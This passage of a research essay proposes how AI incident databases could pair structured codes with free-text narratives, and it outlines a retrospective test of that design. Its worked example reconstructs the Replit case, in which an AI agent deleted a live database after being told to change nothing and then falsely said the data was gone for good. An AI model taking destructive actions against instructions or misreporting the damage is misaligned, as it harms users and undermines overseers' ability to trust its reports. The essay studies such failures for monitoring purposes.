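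Wu also wants reports to state how long a failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. The failures Wu studied lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and people looking at the output caught about 70% of them, while most automated checks kept showing that everything was fine. Another field can list missing evidence. The coding schema in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) has separate columns for the evidence available and the evidence still needed, so an investigator can see what to request before a company deletes it.

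Each code carries the name and version of its list, the date, the coder, a confidence label and the passage that supports it. Confidence labels let analysts test how much doubtful cases affect the results. Kumar and colleagues flagged the records in their registry where it was debatable whether the agent itself had acted. Real harm occurred in 33% of the records they coded as agent actions, but that share could range from 27% to 42% depending on how they reassigned the flagged records.

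Coders should also be only as specific as the text allows. Wang and colleagues based their 12 categories on observable evidence rather than inferred intentions, and found that reports rarely described the surrounding conditions consistently enough for finer coding.

The residual codes need narrow definitions. The codebook for *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, lets coders mark misuse as "unclear" only if the material doesn't show how someone used the system, not merely because the system's intended purpose is unstated. Coders who choose "no term fits" should have to describe the missing term in a sentence. They should also record this code separately for each list, since a failure can be missing from MIT's taxonomy but present in OWASP's.

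### Who reads what, and when

Imagine a database that receives 200 reports a month. Coders mark ten of them "no term fits" and 20 "not enough information".

The 20 go back to the reporter or the company with a specific question. Li and colleagues used general codes in this situation. For 77 of their 1,196 GitHub failures, the evidence showed that something outside the agent was responsible but did not identify it. Under their rules, coders return to such cases if logs, comments or a repair reveal the mechanism.

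Two people read each of the ten misfits within a week. One should know how AI systems work and the other the setting, such as a hospital or a bank. They also read 20 randomly chosen reports with ordinary codes, because a coder may have forced an unfamiliar failure into a familiar category.

Once a month, software groups the narratives from the past year, and the readers look at a few from every group that is new or growing. A year is long enough for several reports of a rare failure to accumulate. The grouping should not start from a list of known problems. *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* describes how public health agencies collect short free-text complaints from emergency departments but process them with systems designed mainly for known illnesses. Those systems are poorly suited to events like the one in March 2018, when more than 90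 people in five American states came to hospital with unexplained bleeding. Investigators eventually traced the bleeding to synthetic marijuana containing rat poison.

Wu's rule for adding a category would not work in a large database. If 5% of reports fit no category, two unrelated misfits will arrive in a row by chance two or three times in every 1,000 reports. Li and colleagues' requirement of a shared mechanism is more sensible, but it can delay action on a serious failure. Readers could avoid much of this delay by creating a provisional code when two separate events share a mechanism, or after a single event that caused serious harm or nearly did. At the next yearly revision, the people who maintain the list would make the code permanent, merge it with another or retire it.

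The name should describe what the system did. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* instructs a language model to avoid labels such as "reasoning failure" and "confusion", which could cover almost anything, and recommends names that can be reused when the same failure occurs elsewhere. For example, "Runs a destructive command after an instruction to change nothing" would fit both the Replit and phone network incidents.

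A second coder should then try the definition on a few reports. When Li and colleagues piloted their taxonomy, agreement was low (kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4). They refined the definitions and the rules for borderline cases before coding the full set.

To recode old reports, software searches the stored narratives for possible matches and a person confirms them. The new code goes beside the old one, with its own date. The database should also record which old reports someone checked and found not to match. Otherwise, a count of zero for 2024 could mean that the failure didn't appear in that year's reports or that nobody checked them.

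### The Replit record, filled in

The following report is invented, but its facts come from press accounts of the Replit deletion:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Narrative | "I had told the agent to change nothing. It deleted our live database and said the data was gone for good. I tried the rollback anyway and got everything back." |
| Expected | The agent would stop and ask before changing anything |
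| Surprising | It was wrong about whether I could recover the data |
| Technical facts | Preview, testing and live operation shared one database (added by the company) |
| Who noticed | The user |
| Time unnoticed | Unknown |
| Evidence still needed | Model version, the text the model was processing, command log |

The user might not have known about the shared database, so that entry depends on a follow-up from Replit. Coders could then add:

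| Code | List | Coder | Confidence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3, lack of capability or robustness | MIT, 23 subdomains | Program | Known | "deleted our live database" |
| 3.1, false or misleading information | MIT, 23 subdomains | Person | Known | "said the data was gone for good" |
| No term fits: destructive command against instructions | MIT, 23 subdomains | Person | Known | "told the agent to change nothing" |
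| Rogue Agents | OWASP, December 2025 | Person | Potential | "said the data was gone for good" |
| Not enough information: why the agent ran the command | List of causes | Person | Not applicable | Logs needed |

The real AIID record classifies the type of risk only with code 7.3. With the fuller record, an analyst could see that the instruction came before the deletion and search for other agents that acted against instructions.

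The analyst could also ask questions that nobody had in mind in 2025, such as how often an agent's false account of the damage discourages people from repairing it. No list has a code for this, but the narrative includes it. Someone comparing platforms could look for cases in which testing and live operation shared a database, and would find this one through the technical facts even though the user never mentioned the shared database.

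A coder would have added the OWASP row to the existing record when OWASP published its list, without contacting the user again. The label is "potential" because OWASP's definition involves concealment, and the user could not tell concealment from an honest mistake about recovery. An analyst counting established cases of concealment would leave this record out.

Even with this record, a reader can't tell why the agent ran the command, but can see that the cause is unknown and which logs might show it. Someone who sees only the code 7.3 could assume that an investigator had found a lack of capability.

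### Costs and objections

Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that long forms would discourage people from reporting, while the organisations that receive reports wanted more detail. The 12 forms in their survey each require between 4 and 20 answers. Their own form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The design here could require only three answers from a member of the public: what happened, which product was involved and roughly when. Trained coders would fill in the other fields.

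Companies would have to do more, particularly to preserve logs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that companies bear reporting costs only when an incident occurs, and that regulators can ask for more documentation when the incident is severe. This reasonably addresses the burden of reporting, but not that of preserving logs, which a company must store before it knows whether anything will go wrong.

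A narrative can identify a patient or an employee, and logs can contain entire private conversations. Longpre and colleagues' design scans free text for personal information and gives developers more technical detail than public databases. A database could also restrict access to the original narrative and publish a redacted copy that marks each deletion. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because attackers can sometimes recover identities from anonymised data, as Sidhu and colleagues note. Outside researchers will also have less information than the regulator, so they may miss failures.

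If each reader spends 15 minutes on a report, reviewing the ten misfits and 20 random reports will take two readers a total of 15 hours a month. The follow-up questions and monthly grouping might add ten more hours. A small organisation could manage that. But the FDA was receiving 150,000 device reports a month by 2021, and if the same 5% were misfits, reading each of them twice would occupy more than 20 people full time. A large regulator would have to group the misfits first and read a few from each group, which would make it easier to overlook a failure that appears in only one or two reports.

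More reading and grouping will produce more false alarms, patterns that turn out to mean nothing. Longpre and colleagues also heard that near-identical reports, with small changes to the prompt or output, could flood a database. Software can link reports that are similar in meaning, but it should keep each narrative, since the differences may matter. A provisional code limits the damage from a mistake because the maintainers can retire it. The design will still raise more false alarms than a count of established codes, and readers will sometimes spend a week on a pattern that means nothing.

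*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends that companies report every type of incident, ideally under a common taxonomy such as MIT's combined with a list of harms. Provisional codes can make databases harder to compare, because two databases may invent different codes for the same failure. Using two lists would partly solve this. A short list of harms could stay fixed for several years to show trends, while a longer list of mechanisms could change as people learn more.

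A fixed list doesn't guarantee a meaningful trend either, because counts also depend on how much people use AI and report incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, show how narratives allow a comparison that nobody planned. Their program searched AIID for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or had failed to discourage them, and found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Counting codes would have shown only that rise. The 12 included three safety tests and three composite accounts, some of which concerned very large numbers of people. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the 12 records represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful cases.

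Researchers can use this kind of search to compare years within one database. A drawback of the design is that databases with different provisional codes will remain hard to compare until their maintainers agree on common ones.

### A test that could prove the design wrong

This design assumes that codes and narratives together reveal new failures sooner than either does alone. People can test that assumption with old data. Li and colleagues set a partial precedent when they tested a frozen taxonomy on newer failures, but they measured how many failures the taxonomy covered, not how soon anyone would have noticed the others.

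The IMDRF's list of device problems would suit a first test, because it gained 13 terms between 2023 and 2025. The steps could be:

1. Freeze the list as it stood at the end of 2019.
2. Take MAUDE reports from 2020 onwards and remove any codes or edits that people added later.
3. Ask someone outside the test to choose which of the 13 terms describe problems that the old list really lacked, and to keep the choice secret.
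4. Give reviewers the reports month by month, in the order in which they arrived.
5. Have some teams choose what to investigate from the codes alone, some from the narratives alone and some from both.
6. Allow each team the same number of hours, including the time it spends setting up software.
7. Ask independent judges to record when each team first describes one of the chosen problems clearly enough to recognise, and how many false alarms it raises.

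Teams that start from codes need permission to read the reports included in an unusual count. Otherwise, they could notice the count but never describe the failure behind it. The time they spend reading has to be included in their working hours.

Hindsight is the main threat to the test, because reviewers and language models may already know about the problems. To reduce this risk, the organisers could remove brand names, use models from before 2020 and ask reviewers afterwards which problems they recognised. Older models would handle the narratives less well than current ones, so the test would probably underestimate what narratives can reveal today.

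The organisers should decide in advance what would count against the design. If teams with only codes found the failures just as early, with no more false alarms, the narratives would not be worth the extra work for discovery. If teams with only narratives did as well as those with both, the codes would still be useful for counting but not for finding new failures. With 13 failures and no ties, the combined method would have to find at least 11 sooner than codes alone for chance to be an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.02, two-sided sign test). Each method would also need several teams, so that one unusually good reviewer could not decide the result.

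A second test could use AIID with the MIT taxonomy as it stood at the end of 2024. The target failures could include agents destroying data against instructions and chatbots reinforcing delusions. This test would address the question about AI more directly, but there are fewer suitable failures, and journalists wrote most of the accounts after deciding that the events were newsworthy.

Neither archive can be used to test the surprise field or the order of the questions, because the original reporters never saw this form. An operator could test both on new reports by randomly giving half the reporters the list first and the other half the narrative first. Readers who don't know which version a reporter used would then count each report's relevant details that no code covers.
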